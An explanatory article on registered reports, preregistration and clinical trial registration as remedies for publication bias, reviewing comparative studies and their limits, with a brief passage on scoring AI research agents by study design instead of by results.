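# Registered reports and preregistration as templates for rewarding null results in human and AI research

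## How registered reports work and what problem they address

A registered report is a research paper that a journal accepts before anyone knows its results. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan for review, and if reviewers approve them, the journal commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the study finds. *Cortex*, a neuroscience and psychology journal, launched the format in 2013, and around 300 journals have since adopted it. Preregistration is a looser practice in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan with a time stamp before they see the data, but no one reviews the plan and no journal commits to publishing the results.

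Registered reports and preregistration both respond to a shortage of null results in the scientific literature. A positive result supports the hypothesis being tested, while a null result fails to support it, usually because the researchers found no statistically significant effect. By convention, an effect counts as significant when data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time if no effect existed. That 5 percent is the false-positive rate, written α.

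### Why null results go missing

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to write up, and of journals to publish, positive results more often than null ones. Its size is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. In *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution* (2022), a *Nature Communications* interview, the ecology and evolution researchers Shinichi Nakagawa and Rose O'Dea cite estimates that over 40 percent of projects in their field and 50 percent in medicine are never published. Some of those projects will have ended for lack of money or time, so publication bias explains only part of these figures.

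A researcher on a short contract has an incentive to report positive results. A study that finds nothing takes as long to run as one that finds something, but it brings less reward. The researcher may have to submit it to several journals, or may give up and leave it unpublished. If it is published, fewer people cite it. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) points to work on clinical trials in which negative results drew between two and ten times fewer citations than positive ones. Chambers and Tzavella call the underlying conflict the results paradox, because scientists learn as students not to influence their results, then find that journals, funders and hiring committees want clear, novel, positive findings.

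Researchers can leave an unwelcome null result unpublished, but they can also disguise it through p-hacking or HARKing. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches significance. The European Network for Open Criminology's *Advancing the Standard Model of Publishing*, a how-to guide for authors, lists typical methods: rerunning the analysis with other tests, control variables or outcome measures, and dropping or merging experimental conditions. HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, means rewriting the hypothesis so that the paper seems to have predicted what the data showed. Readers of the finished paper can't easily spot either practice. The idea doesn't always come from the authors, and Nakagawa has seen reviewers ask for a new introduction that would fit the results better.

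Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of how many positive results a literature ought to contain. Suppose that a share π of the hypotheses in some field are true. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If researchers test each hypothesis once and publish everything, then

share of positive results = π × power + (1 − π) × α

The true hypotheses supply the π × power term and the false ones supply the rest. With α at 5 percent, the formula gives these shares:

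| Share of hypotheses that are true (π) | 20% power | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 24% | 28% |
| 50% | 13% | 43% | 50% |
| 75% | 16% | 61% | 73% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 95% |

*Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. Even if every hypothesis tested were true, studies with 95 percent power would produce positive results only 95 percent of the time. To reach 96 percent honestly, a field would need power of at least 96 percent and hypotheses that were almost certain to be true, and there would then seem to be little reason to run the studies.

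P-hacking raises the share by raising the real value of α. When no effect exists, a single test is non-significant with probability 0.95, so a researcher who runs ten independent tests gets at least one significant result with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Ten analyses of one data set usually overlap heavily, so they tend to inflate α less than this.

For ten separate studies, though, the 40 percent applies in full, and Chambers and Tzavella describe a strategy of running many small studies and reporting the most persuasive. For the same effect, a study with 20 percent power needs roughly an eighth as many participants as one with 90 percent power, so ten small studies need only slightly more participants in total than one large study. If the effect is real, at least one of the ten will be positive about 89 percent of the time, practically the same as for the large study.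 If there is no effect, at least one will be positive 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the large study. Researchers whose careers depend on positive results therefore have a strong incentive to run the ten small studies.

### From plan to published paper

Most of what follows comes from guidance by Chambers and Tzavella and by Binney and colleagues. Christopher Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, brought registered reports to *Cortex* and edits them at several journals, so he knows the procedure well but is not a neutral judge of its merits.

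Reviewers assess a registered report twice. At Stage 1, researchers submit an introduction, hypotheses, and a methods section in the future tense that specifies the analysis, including the rules for excluding data. In its author guidelines, *Registered Reports*, the publisher MDPI also asks for a calculation of statistical power or a Bayesian equivalent, any existing pilot data, and a statement that funding and ethical approval are already in place. Editors screen submissions and send the promising ones to reviewers.

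Reviewers check whether the hypotheses are precise and could answer the research question, and whether an expert could repeat the study from its description alone. They also check that the hypotheses follow from the theory, and that the sample size, statistical test and interpretation of each possible outcome follow from the hypotheses, so authors must commit in advance to what a null result would mean. *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* also judge the importance of the question, while *Cortex* and *Royal Society Open Science* judge only its scientific validity. Either policy fits the format so long as editors apply it before they know the results.

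Many journals require high statistical power. *Cortex* requires 90 percent power at a stricter α of 2 percent, or else a plan to collect data until the data are at least six times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. High power matters because it makes a null result stronger evidence that there is no effect. If no effect exists, a study at the usual α of 5 percent returns a null 95 percent of the time. If the effect does exist, a study with 90 percent power returns a null 10 percent of the time. A null is therefore 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. At 20 percent power the ratio is only 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19. A reader who began at even odds would put the chance of no effect at about 90 percent after a null from the first study, but at 54 percent after a null from the second.

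Editors have reason to reject null results from small studies, because those results carry almost no information. A promise to publish null results is worthwhile only when the study is strong enough for a null result to be informative.

The 9.5 compares no effect with an effect of the size that the authors assumed in planning. If the true effect is smaller, even a large study may well miss it, so Stage 1 reviewers ask where the assumed size came from. Binney and colleagues note that editors often steer authors away from published estimates, which publication bias may have inflated, and towards the smallest effect that would matter. The resulting samples are often ten times larger than in regular papers. Chambers and Tzavella also warn reviewers against letting authors treat a non-significant result as proof of absence. Authors who want to claim absence need a method that can support it, such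 as a Bayesian test or an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a threshold fixed beforehand.

A study can also return a null result because something went wrong in the experiment. The Stage 1 plan should therefore include outcome-neutral checks, which test whether the experiment worked regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. The usual example is a positive control. Researchers testing a new painkiller might give one group a drug known to work; if that group reports no relief, the pain measure is faulty and the result for the new drug can't be interpreted. Other checks test whether participants received the intended treatment or whether the data meet a quality standard. The checks have to be independent of the main hypotheses, and reviewers want statistical checks to have enough power. The checks also address the worry that authors might get careless once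 they are promised publication, because a journal can reject a study that fails them.

When editors are satisfied, they grant in-principle acceptance, which commits the journal to publishing the final paper if the authors carry out the approved plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence. The authors then normally deposit the plan in a repository, publicly or under a temporary embargo. In 2018 only half of 70 adopting journals required a public plan, partly because others had copied the original rules at *Cortex*, which omitted this requirement. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 87 percent of 213 journals had such a policy, though its enforcement had not yet been checked.

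Then the authors run the study. If the plan goes wrong, the format allows limited changes, which Binney and colleagues describe as minor and subject to editorial approval. Nakagawa and O'Dea add that practice varies between journals: some authors request an amendment to the approved plan, others list the deviations in the final paper, and the editor decides whether a deviation is large enough to void the acceptance.

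At Stage 2 the authors resubmit the same introduction and methods, now in the past tense, with results and discussion added. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and explained any departures from it, that the outcome-neutral checks succeeded, and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reassess the theory or the methods. Reviewers can raise a flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1, and the authors will usually have to discuss it as a limitation, but the journal still publishes the paper except in rare cases of severe error. The template at the start of TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* rules out decisions based on the perceived importance, novelty or clarity of the results.

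Authors may report exploratory analyses, meaning those they thought of after seeing the data, if they label them as exploratory. The paper's main conclusions cannot rest on them. Reviewers may suggest such analyses, but authors need not run them unless they want to draw conclusions that go beyond the planned tests. Without this rule, a reviewer who disliked a null result could keep asking for new analyses until one came out positive.

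Journals hardly ever reject registered reports at Stage 2. Chambers and Tzavella put the rate at zero for three of the journals where Chambers handled registered reports at the time, *Cortex*, the *European Journal of Neuroscience* and *Royal Society Open Science*. Selection happens earlier, and it may be less strict than usual. Houck, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Registered reports in forensic science*, report that *PLOS Biology* accepted 88 percent of its registered reports, most after substantial revision, against 50 percent of regular submissions. They suggest that reviewers could help fix the methods while they could still be changed. Authors who choose a demanding format may also submit better plans, and the two percentages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

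### How far the format has spread

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1966 that editors judge research by its procedures alone. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of registered reports from 1976 until 1992, but few other scientists noticed. Researchers proposed the modern form at *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* in 2012, and both journals began offering it in 2013.

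Journals adopted registered reports slowly at first and then quickly. Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018), in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, found 91 adopting journals and 91 finished reports by February 2018. The accepted manuscript of Chambers and Tzavella's review gives a count of 295 adopting journals, of which 81 had published a total of 483 finished reports, so most adopters had yet to publish one. A later survey, *Registered report adoption in academic journals*, counted 278 journals in July 2023. The lower number probably reflects a narrower definition, since the survey included only journals that offered the format as a regular option, but it does suggest that the rapid growth had levelled off. The share of adopting journals in broad fields ranged from 0 to 7 percent. It was highest in psychology and psychiatry, and 1 percent or less in medicine and economics.

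*Nature*'s publisher announced in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026) that the journal would accept registered reports in every field it covers. It had previously accepted them only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. The new policy also allows work that tests no hypothesis, such as large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods. R&D World's *Nature opens its anti-publications-bias format to all fields* adds that authors must still report unplanned analyses separately from the main results.

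The format fits some research badly. Stage 1 review typically delays the start of a study by several months, which is a problem for researchers on short contracts and for fieldwork tied to a season. Researchers who study rare conditions cannot recruit enough patients for high statistical power, and ethics committees may refuse a sample that they consider larger than necessary. Binney and colleagues found that one of 62 registered reports accepted between 2018 and 2022 at *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer the format, involved people with a neurological or similar condition, compared with nearly half of the journal's ordinary papers from 2022.

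### Two mechanisms

In a registered report, researchers fix their plan in advance and the journal accepts the paper before the results are known. Either change can also occur separately. Fixing the plan removes the researchers' freedom in the analysis. If they have named their test, exclusions and hypothesis before the data exist, they can't p-hack or HARK (hypothesize after the results are known) without visibly departing from the record. Early acceptance removes the extra reward for a positive result, at least in getting published.

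In the formula above, a fixed plan keeps α near its nominal 5 percent, and early acceptance ensures that null results get counted. Other practices have only one of these features.

| Practice | Plan fixed before the data? | Accepted before reviewers know the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper | No | No |
| Preregistration | Yes, but unreviewed and not binding | No |
| Clinical trial registration | Yes, in a public registry | No |
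| Published protocol | Yes, usually peer reviewed, not binding | No |
| Results-blind review | No | Yes |
| Registered report | Yes, peer reviewed and binding | Yes |

Medicine went furthest in having researchers fix their plans in advance. A 1997 US law required them to register certain trials, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in its journals. These rules did not require journals to publish trials with null results.

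Preregistration constrains researchers even less outside medicine. Binney and colleagues rate it low on control of both researcher bias and publication bias, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements. Few if any journals require reviewers to compare a paper with its preregistration, and on AsPredicted, one of the main platforms, a plan can stay private forever. A researcher with a preregistered null result must still either try to persuade a reluctant journal to publish it or leave it unpublished. Preregistration does give interested readers a record to check, if the researchers make it public.

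In results-blind review, authors finish the study and then send reviewers a version without the results. Editors therefore can't favour positive results, but the authors may have p-hacked before submitting, and reviewers see the study too late to improve its design.

Registered reports protect less well against p-hacking when authors already know something about the data, but they still protect against publication bias because reviewers decide without knowing the results. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that reviews plans independently of journals, sorts submissions into six levels by how much the authors know about the data. At level 6, no data exist yet. At level 1, the authors have seen the key variables and certify only that they have not run the planned analyses, so the platform requires strict countermeasures such as a very conservative significance threshold or a blinded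 analyst.

Even when a journal accepts null and positive results alike, press coverage and prizes may still favour the positive ones. Citations seem to be less of a problem. Chambers and Tzavella mention a preprint in which 70 registered reports were cited as often as comparable papers, or slightly more.

### Outcome reward and design reward

The same choice of what to reward arises with AI research agents, which are language-model systems that plan, run and write up experiments with little human help. Developers train and evaluate these agents with scores. An outcome reward is a score that depends on the result, such as a gain on a benchmark, so a sound experiment that finds nothing gets little reward, much as it does at an ordinary journal. A design reward is a score for the study plan, given before anyone knows the results. It corresponds to Stage 1, and it would also need a counterpart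 to Stage 2 to check that the agent ran the experiment it proposed and reported what it found. It is an open question whether people or models can judge plans well enough to make such a score worth training on, and evidence from human research is directly relevant.

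## Registered reports compared with ordinary psychology papers

Most comparisons of registered reports with ordinary papers come from psychology, where the format is most common. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) is the source of the figures Binney and colleagues cite: 96 percent positive results in ordinary papers and 44 percent in registered reports.

### Coding the first hypothesis

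Scheel and colleagues compared all 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They found the ordinary papers by searching 633 journals for the phrase "test* the hypothes*", where each asterisk stands for any ending, repeating a search that Fanelli had used in 2010. For the first hypothesis in each paper, they recorded whether the authors claimed support, counting partial support as support.

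The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers (roughly 146 of 152) and 44 percent of the registered reports (roughly 31 of 71). The rate of null results was therefore 4 percent and 56 percent, respectively.

Direct replications, which repeat an earlier study as closely as possible, might explain some of the gap, because researchers often replicate findings they have reason to doubt. When Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications, the share of positive results rose to 50 percent in registered reports and stayed at 96 percent in ordinary papers.

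*An excess of positive results* words its causal claim differently in its preprint and journal versions. The preprint's abstract states that registered reports had "led to" a much larger proportion of negative results in print, but also that the study had not directly tested whether the format reduces bias. The journal version describes reduced bias as a plausible factor, which is closer to what a comparison of published papers can support.

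The formula from the previous section shows what the 44 percent would mean if registered reports were free of bias. At 80 percent power and an α of 5 percent,

π = (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.52

so about half of the tested hypotheses would be true. At 95 percent power the answer is 43 percent. With only 71 papers, chance could move the 44 percent by about 12 points either way, which puts the share of true hypotheses anywhere between roughly a third and two thirds. These are all believable figures for a working science.

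To see how much bias would produce this gap, suppose that ordinary psychology studies test the same sort of hypotheses as registered reports and also get positive results 44 percent of the time. If every positive result were published, only about 3 percent of null results could be published for the positive share to reach 96 percent. That is much stronger selection against null results than in the best-known example from medicine. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites work on antidepressant trials in which 98 percent of positive trials and 48 percent of negative ones were published. Those rates would raise the positive share from 44 percent to only 62 percent. If researchers also made ten independent attempts at every hypothesis and kept the best result, the share would reach about 83 percent.

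Psychologists may well withhold more null results than drug companies do, since no regulator sees their unpublished studies. But the shortfall suggests something besides bias could contribute to the 96 percent, such as the kind of hypothesis ordinary papers test or the order in which authors present their hypotheses.

### Counting every hypothesis

Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted all the hypotheses in a set of registered reports. From a Center for Open Science list of 127 biomedical and psychological reports, they kept 113, which contained 296 distinct hypotheses. The data did not support 60.5 percent of these. The figure was 66.0 percent for hypotheses in replication studies and 54.5 percent for those in original research, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

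The 60.5 percent is a share of hypotheses, although *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* gives it as a share of papers. It also lacks a proper comparison group, because Allen and Mehler did not code any ordinary papers. They relied on published estimates that 5 to 20 percent of results in the traditional literature are null, and tested their figure against a more generous 30 percent. *Correction* (Allen and Mehler, 2019) names the right sources for those estimates, one of which is a survey of p-values in the tables and figures of leading science journals. A share of p-values isn't strictly comparable to a share of hypotheses. Allen and Mehler called their analysis exploratory.

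In a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. Scheel and colleagues could not do this because only three journals in their sample had published both kinds of paper. Journals that offer registered reports may also require open data or fuller reporting, which may make their ordinary papers better than average. Matching within journals removes that difference.

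O'Mahony coded every hypothesis in each paper, including some only implied by the research questions. Excluding papers in which a coder could identify no hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers. In the average registered report, 46 percent of hypotheses had full or partial support, compared with 78 percent in the average ordinary paper. If only full support counts, the figures are 35 and 62 percent.

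O'Mahony presents these results as confirming the earlier work. They agree in direction, but the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 32. Nearly all of the change comes from ordinary papers, where the share of positive results drops from 96 to 78 percent, while the figure for registered reports hardly moves. Scheel and colleagues had suspected something like this, because researchers can put a supported hypothesis first in an ordinary paper but tend to keep the planned order in a registered report. Counting only first hypotheses would then overstate the share of positive results in ordinary papers.

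The choice of coding also affects how strongly the figure for ordinary papers suggests bias. A figure of 78 percent is possible without bias, but 97 percent of researchers' hypotheses would have to be true at 80 percent power, or about 81 percent at 95 percent power. A figure of 96 percent would be impossible without bias at either power level.

O'Mahony's coders knew which papers were registered reports, as did those of Scheel and colleagues, and a coder who expects more null results in registered reports may read an ambiguous sentence as reporting one. O'Mahony also had to develop the coding rules during the study and so did not preregister it. In a smaller check of 12 papers of each kind, some of the ordinary papers and none of the registered reports showed signs of HARKing, but 24 papers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

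Registered reports are cited about as often as other papers, but O'Mahony also found that, within both groups, papers with more supported hypotheses tended to have more citations. So a researcher with an accepted plan can be sure of publishing a null result, but may still expect it to be cited less.

### Preregistration without acceptance

Preregistered papers have a fixed plan but no early acceptance, so they help show whether the plan or the early acceptance produces the null results in registered reports.

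Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared 900 effects drawn at random from papers without preregistration with 93 effects from papers with it. They expressed each effect as a correlation, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. A researcher who wants 80 percent power needs about 58 participants to detect a correlation of 0.36 and about 300 to detect one of 0.16, so anyone who plans a study around the typical published effect may recruit far too few people.

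The share of positive results differed too, though less. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that it was 79 percent without preregistration and 64 percent with it. They also describe a comparison of preregistered and ordinary papers from the same journal issues, where the share was 66 percent for ordinary papers and 48 percent for preregistered ones. But both sets of preregistered papers included registered reports, so neither comparison isolates the effect of fixing a plan in advance.

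Wiseman and Watt know of only one earlier study in psychology that compared preregistered studies with ordinary ones and left out registered reports. It paired each of 193 studies that had earned either a journal's badge for preregistration or a cash prize with an ordinary paper from the same year that shared many of its references. The average share of positive results was 69 percent in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, averaging 0.29 against 0.36, but the difference could have been due to chance. Preregistration was associated with better planning. More than half of the preregistered studies justified their sample size with a power calculation, compared with under a quarter of the ordinary ones, and their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116.

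The result is imprecise, with a 99 percent confidence interval compatible with a share of positive results in preregistered studies between about 55 and 79 percent. The study could therefore have missed a modest effect of preregistration, but not one as large as the gap O'Mahony found for registered reports.

The researchers also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered papers, they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. Ordinary papers have no plan, so the researchers counted every statistical result except checks and analyses labelled exploratory. This included minor results that authors had less reason to push towards significance, which may have lowered the share of positive results in ordinary papers and hidden a real difference. Larger samples could also have raised the share among the preregistered studies, although adjusting for sample size made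 no difference.

Even so, the finding is what one would expect if early acceptance accounts for much of the difference between registered reports and ordinary papers. The comparison included only published studies, so it missed any preregistered null results that psychologists left unpublished. Some of the published papers may also have departed from their preregistered plans, which can be checked only by comparing the two.

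### A field where null results are the likely truth

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, offers a check on this. If no such abilities exist, as most scientists think, every hypothesis in the field is false, so π in the formula is zero and the expected share of positive results is α, or 5 percent. A share well above that points to p-hacking, selective publication or faulty experiments.

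Martin Johnson, a parapsychologist at the University of Utrecht, argued in 1974 that before an experiment began, an editor should promise to publish it whatever the outcome. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* used his idea as an early version of registered reports, publishing papers accepted this way alongside ordinary ones. In *Registered Reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) counted the journal's results. The 25 papers accepted in advance tested 131 hypotheses, with statistically significant results for 8.4 percent, compared with 28.4 percent of the 232 hypotheses tested in the 35 ordinary papers.

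The first figure has an uncertainty range of 4.0 to 16.8 percent, which includes the 5 percent expected by chance alone. The second is nearly six times that 5 percent. The coding was also more careful than in the comparisons above. An assistant removed the front page of each paper, where a footnote revealed how the journal had accepted it, and shuffled the papers before two of the comparison's authors coded them. Neither the type of psychic ability tested nor the date of publication explained the difference.

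The objection that authors choose registered reports when they expect a null result applies less to this evidence than to the rest, because if all the hypotheses are false, an author's choice among them can't change how often an honest test succeeds. Authors who submitted plans in advance may still have run tighter experiments, with fewer ways for a participant to pick up the answer by ordinary means, and Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot accept that differences in design or quality could explain the difference in results. The journal's procedure was also looser than the modern one, with no second review after the data came in. As far as anyone knows, the editors did not keep the original plans, so no one can check whether authors followed them.

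Wiseman and Watt later examined a more recent case, the registry for parapsychology studies that the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh opened in 2012. Its administrators review the plan of every confirmatory study (one that tests a stated hypothesis) and ask for changes to nearly all of them. Researchers cannot withdraw or alter a plan once testing has started. By November 2025, 38 confirmatory studies had posted results. Of their 100 hypotheses, 16 percent were supported, compared with 46.6 percent of 204 hypotheses in unregistered papers from the same nine journals and the same years.

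Wiseman and Watt conclude that registration without journal acceptance can work, provided that someone scrutinises the plans and makes them public. They suggest that the studies with badges and prizes showed no effect because ordinary registries let researchers police themselves. But the Edinburgh registry also invites researchers to post their results whether or not a journal publishes them, while the comparison group contains only published papers. The registry may therefore show more null results because it gives them an outlet, much as early acceptance does. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

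The data are also incomplete, since 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results. Researchers had abandoned five of those 15. Watt also helped found the registry, and she and Wiseman coded the papers themselves.

| Comparison | Accepted before results? | Positive, registered or preregistered | Positive, ordinary | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Yes | 44% | 96% | First hypothesis in each paper |
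| The same, without direct replications | Yes | 50% | 96% | First hypothesis in each paper |
| Allen and Mehler | Yes | 40% | Not coded | All hypotheses |
| O’Mahony | Yes | 46% | 78% | Average share of hypotheses per paper |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Some | 64% | 79% | One key result per paper |
| Studies with badges or prizes | No | 69% | 68% | Average share of results per paper |
| *European Journal of Parapsychology* | Yes | 8% | 28% | All formal hypotheses |
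| Edinburgh registry | No, but plans reviewed | 16% | 47% | All formal hypotheses |

Counting methods differ between rows, so it is unwise to compare figures across them. Every row that compares an ordinary group with an early-acceptance group shows a gap. The two rows without early acceptance have conflicting results.

### Whether authors explain the gap

None of these researchers assigned authors to a format. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that scientists may save registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, because a promise of publication protects them if the hypothesis fails. Researchers who choose the format may also be more careful to begin with, and quality ratings of registered reports can help check this.

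Applied to O'Mahony's figures of 46 and 78 percent, the formula gives a rough idea of how much of the gap the choice of hypothesis could explain. If both groups have 80 percent power and registered reports are free of bias, about 55 percent of the hypotheses in registered reports are true. For the choice of hypothesis to explain the whole gap, 97 percent of the hypotheses in ordinary papers would have to be true. If 70 percent were true, which already seems generous, honest reporting would produce 57.5 percent positive results. The choice of hypothesis would then explain a little over a third of the gap, and something else would have to explain the rest. The 70 percent is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the true share.

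Low power is a poor explanation for the extra null results. Registered reports usually have larger samples than ordinary papers, which should, if anything, have raised their share of positive results.

The self-selection argument has two versions. Some authors may have planned to test a doubtful hypothesis anyway and chosen a registered report as the safest route to publication. If so, the format has only created a new category of paper for null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished or appeared in another journal. Others may test a doubtful hypothesis only because the format exists. Then the format has caused more null results, but by changing which questions people ask, not by making them more honest about the answers. Counting published papers can't distinguish between these two explanations.

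### What a decisive trial would need

Few studies of open-science reforms are randomised. Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, searched the literature up to August 2023 for evaluations of measures such as journal policies, reporting guidelines and data sharing. Of the 105 studies they included, five were randomised experiments, 61 compared separate groups without randomising them, and 25 looked only at what happened after a measure came in. Only 15 of the 105 tested whether research became easier to reproduce or replicate. The rest measured something that might lead to this, such as whether authors shared their data.

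A decisive trial of registered reports would have to assign the format at random instead of letting authors choose it. Journals could invite Stage 1 submissions as usual and have reviewers approve the plans before the draw. Half of the authors would then receive in-principle acceptance. The other half would preregister their approved plans, run their studies and submit the results as ordinary papers, with no promise of publication. Because all the plans would have passed the same review, the two groups should have equally risky hypotheses and equally careful authors, and the trial would measure the effect of acceptance alone. Measuring the effect of peer review on the plan would require a third group that ran its studies without reviewers' comments.

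For each study, the organisers would need the result for the main hypothesis named in the plan, which every author would report to them whether or not a paper appeared. They would also need to record what the published paper, if there is one, claims about that hypothesis. If the results reported to the organisers differed between the groups, that would suggest that authors without acceptance had p-hacked or carried out the plan differently. If those results matched but the published claims differed, selective publication or selective reporting would be the likelier cause. Coders should not see the format or the journal, as in the study of the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

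The trial would need about 97 completed studies in each group to have 80 percent power to detect a difference between 44 and 64 percent positive results. To detect a difference of 10 points with the same power, it would need about 390 in each group, or nearly 800 in total. Chambers and Tzavella counted only 483 finished registered reports across all journals. Authors who lost the draw could also take their approved plan to another journal that offers the format. The organisers would have to analyse those authors in their original group, which would make any real effect of acceptance look smaller than it is.

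## Trial registration in medicine and whether researchers keep to their plans

Leading medical journals require authors to register a clinical trial in advance but seldom accept the paper before the results exist, so medicine helps to show the effect of a fixed plan without guaranteed publication. If null results became more common once registration began, a likely reason would be that researchers could no longer choose their outcome measure after seeing the data.

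### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder of medical research, had funded the trials between 1970 and 2012, and each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. For every trial, Kaplan and Irvin recorded the result on the primary outcome, the main measure the treatment was meant to change.

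Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published in 2000 or later. One trial in each group showed harm and the rest found no significant effect, so the share of null results rose from 40 to 88 percent.

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in the year that divides the two groups of trials. All 25 of the later trials were registered there before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Researchers have to name the primary outcome when they register a trial. A heart trial measures many things, including deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries, and researchers who haven't committed to one of these can present whichever improved as the main result.

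Kaplan and Irvin also looked beyond the primary outcomes of the later trials, whose authors no longer had this freedom. Twelve of the 25 trials reported a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome, which their authors could have made the main result without registration. Between 48 and 56 percent of the later trials could then have claimed a benefit, depending on whether the twelve include the two with a positive primary outcome. That is close to the 57 percent before 2000.

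The calculation shows that earlier authors could have chosen a favorable outcome after seeing their results, but not that they did. Seven of the 30 early papers named no primary outcome. Even if all seven were among the 17 positive trials, 10 of the remaining 23 (43 percent) would still be positive. Some of those 10 may also have switched outcomes, since authors can name a primary outcome in the finished paper that they hadn't planned. Comparing the early papers with their original protocols would show whether they switched, but Kaplan and Irvin compared only the published results.

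They did test several other explanations. A shift toward comparing new drugs with effective older ones would have made benefits harder to show, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, at 60 percent before 2000 and 64 percent after. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain the fall, because large trials rarely go unpublished and any tendency to hide null results would have made the later trials look more positive. Better trial management should have made real benefits easier to detect. Industry support, which 23 of the 25 later trials had in some form, should have made results more positive, although early papers disclosed it too rarely for a proper comparison.

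Kaplan and Irvin also doubt that researchers had run out of effective drugs, because regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials. This argument is weaker, since a drug can win approval for lowering blood pressure or cholesterol and still fail to prevent heart attacks.

Kaplan and Irvin say two explanations remain open. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute may also have chosen questions with more uncertain answers for the later trials. It was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of them, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Every later trial was in the registry and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin therefore make no causal claim.

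Some trials use a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for illness or death. By a rough classification of the trials on their list, 16 of the 30 early ones used a surrogate, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Surrogates are often easier to improve, so this shift away from them could have produced more null results.

| Trials showing a significant benefit | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
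|---|---|---|
| All trials, primary outcome | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Trials with a surrogate primary outcome | 10 of 16 (63%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Trials with a clinical primary outcome | 7 of 14 (50%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Deaths from any cause, where reported | 5 of 24 (21%) | 0 or 1 of 25 |

The fall is just as steep among trials that measured illness or death directly, so the shift away from surrogates explains little of it. The last row points the other way. Authors have little room to redefine death from any cause, yet benefits on that outcome seem to have become rarer too. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but it fits the idea that later treatments had less to add to ordinary care. (Kaplan and Irvin count one later trial, which stopped early, as a benefit in one place and not in another.)

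The second check is when the trials were registered. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist, so their investigators can only have registered them partway through. Seventeen of those 18 found no benefit. Registering midway may have been enough to hold the investigators to their plans, since they would usually not have seen the results yet. If it wasn't, something that changed before registration must have produced the null results.

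### Registered and unregistered trials side by side

Comparing trials of the same treatment removes some of these difficulties. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) examined 67 meta-analyses, each pooling several trials of one treatment against a placebo or no treatment. Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials registered at or near the start with trials registered later or never.

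Dechartres and colleagues measured effects as odds ratios, where 1 means that the treatment makes no difference and lower numbers mean a larger benefit. The odds ratios in trials without timely registration were on average 0.81 times those in trials with it. If a treatment's odds ratio were 0.80 in trials with timely registration, for instance, it would be about 0.65 in the others. The confidence interval for the 0.81 figure ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes no difference between the two groups of trials. They call the result a trend and warn that their sample may have been too small.

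Registration may not have caused even this modest gap. The unregistered trials had a median of 87 patients, compared with 242 in those registered on time, and small trials tend to report larger effects for other reasons. Dechartres and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons that disagreed. In cardiology, registered trials were less likely to report positive findings, but registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the drug.

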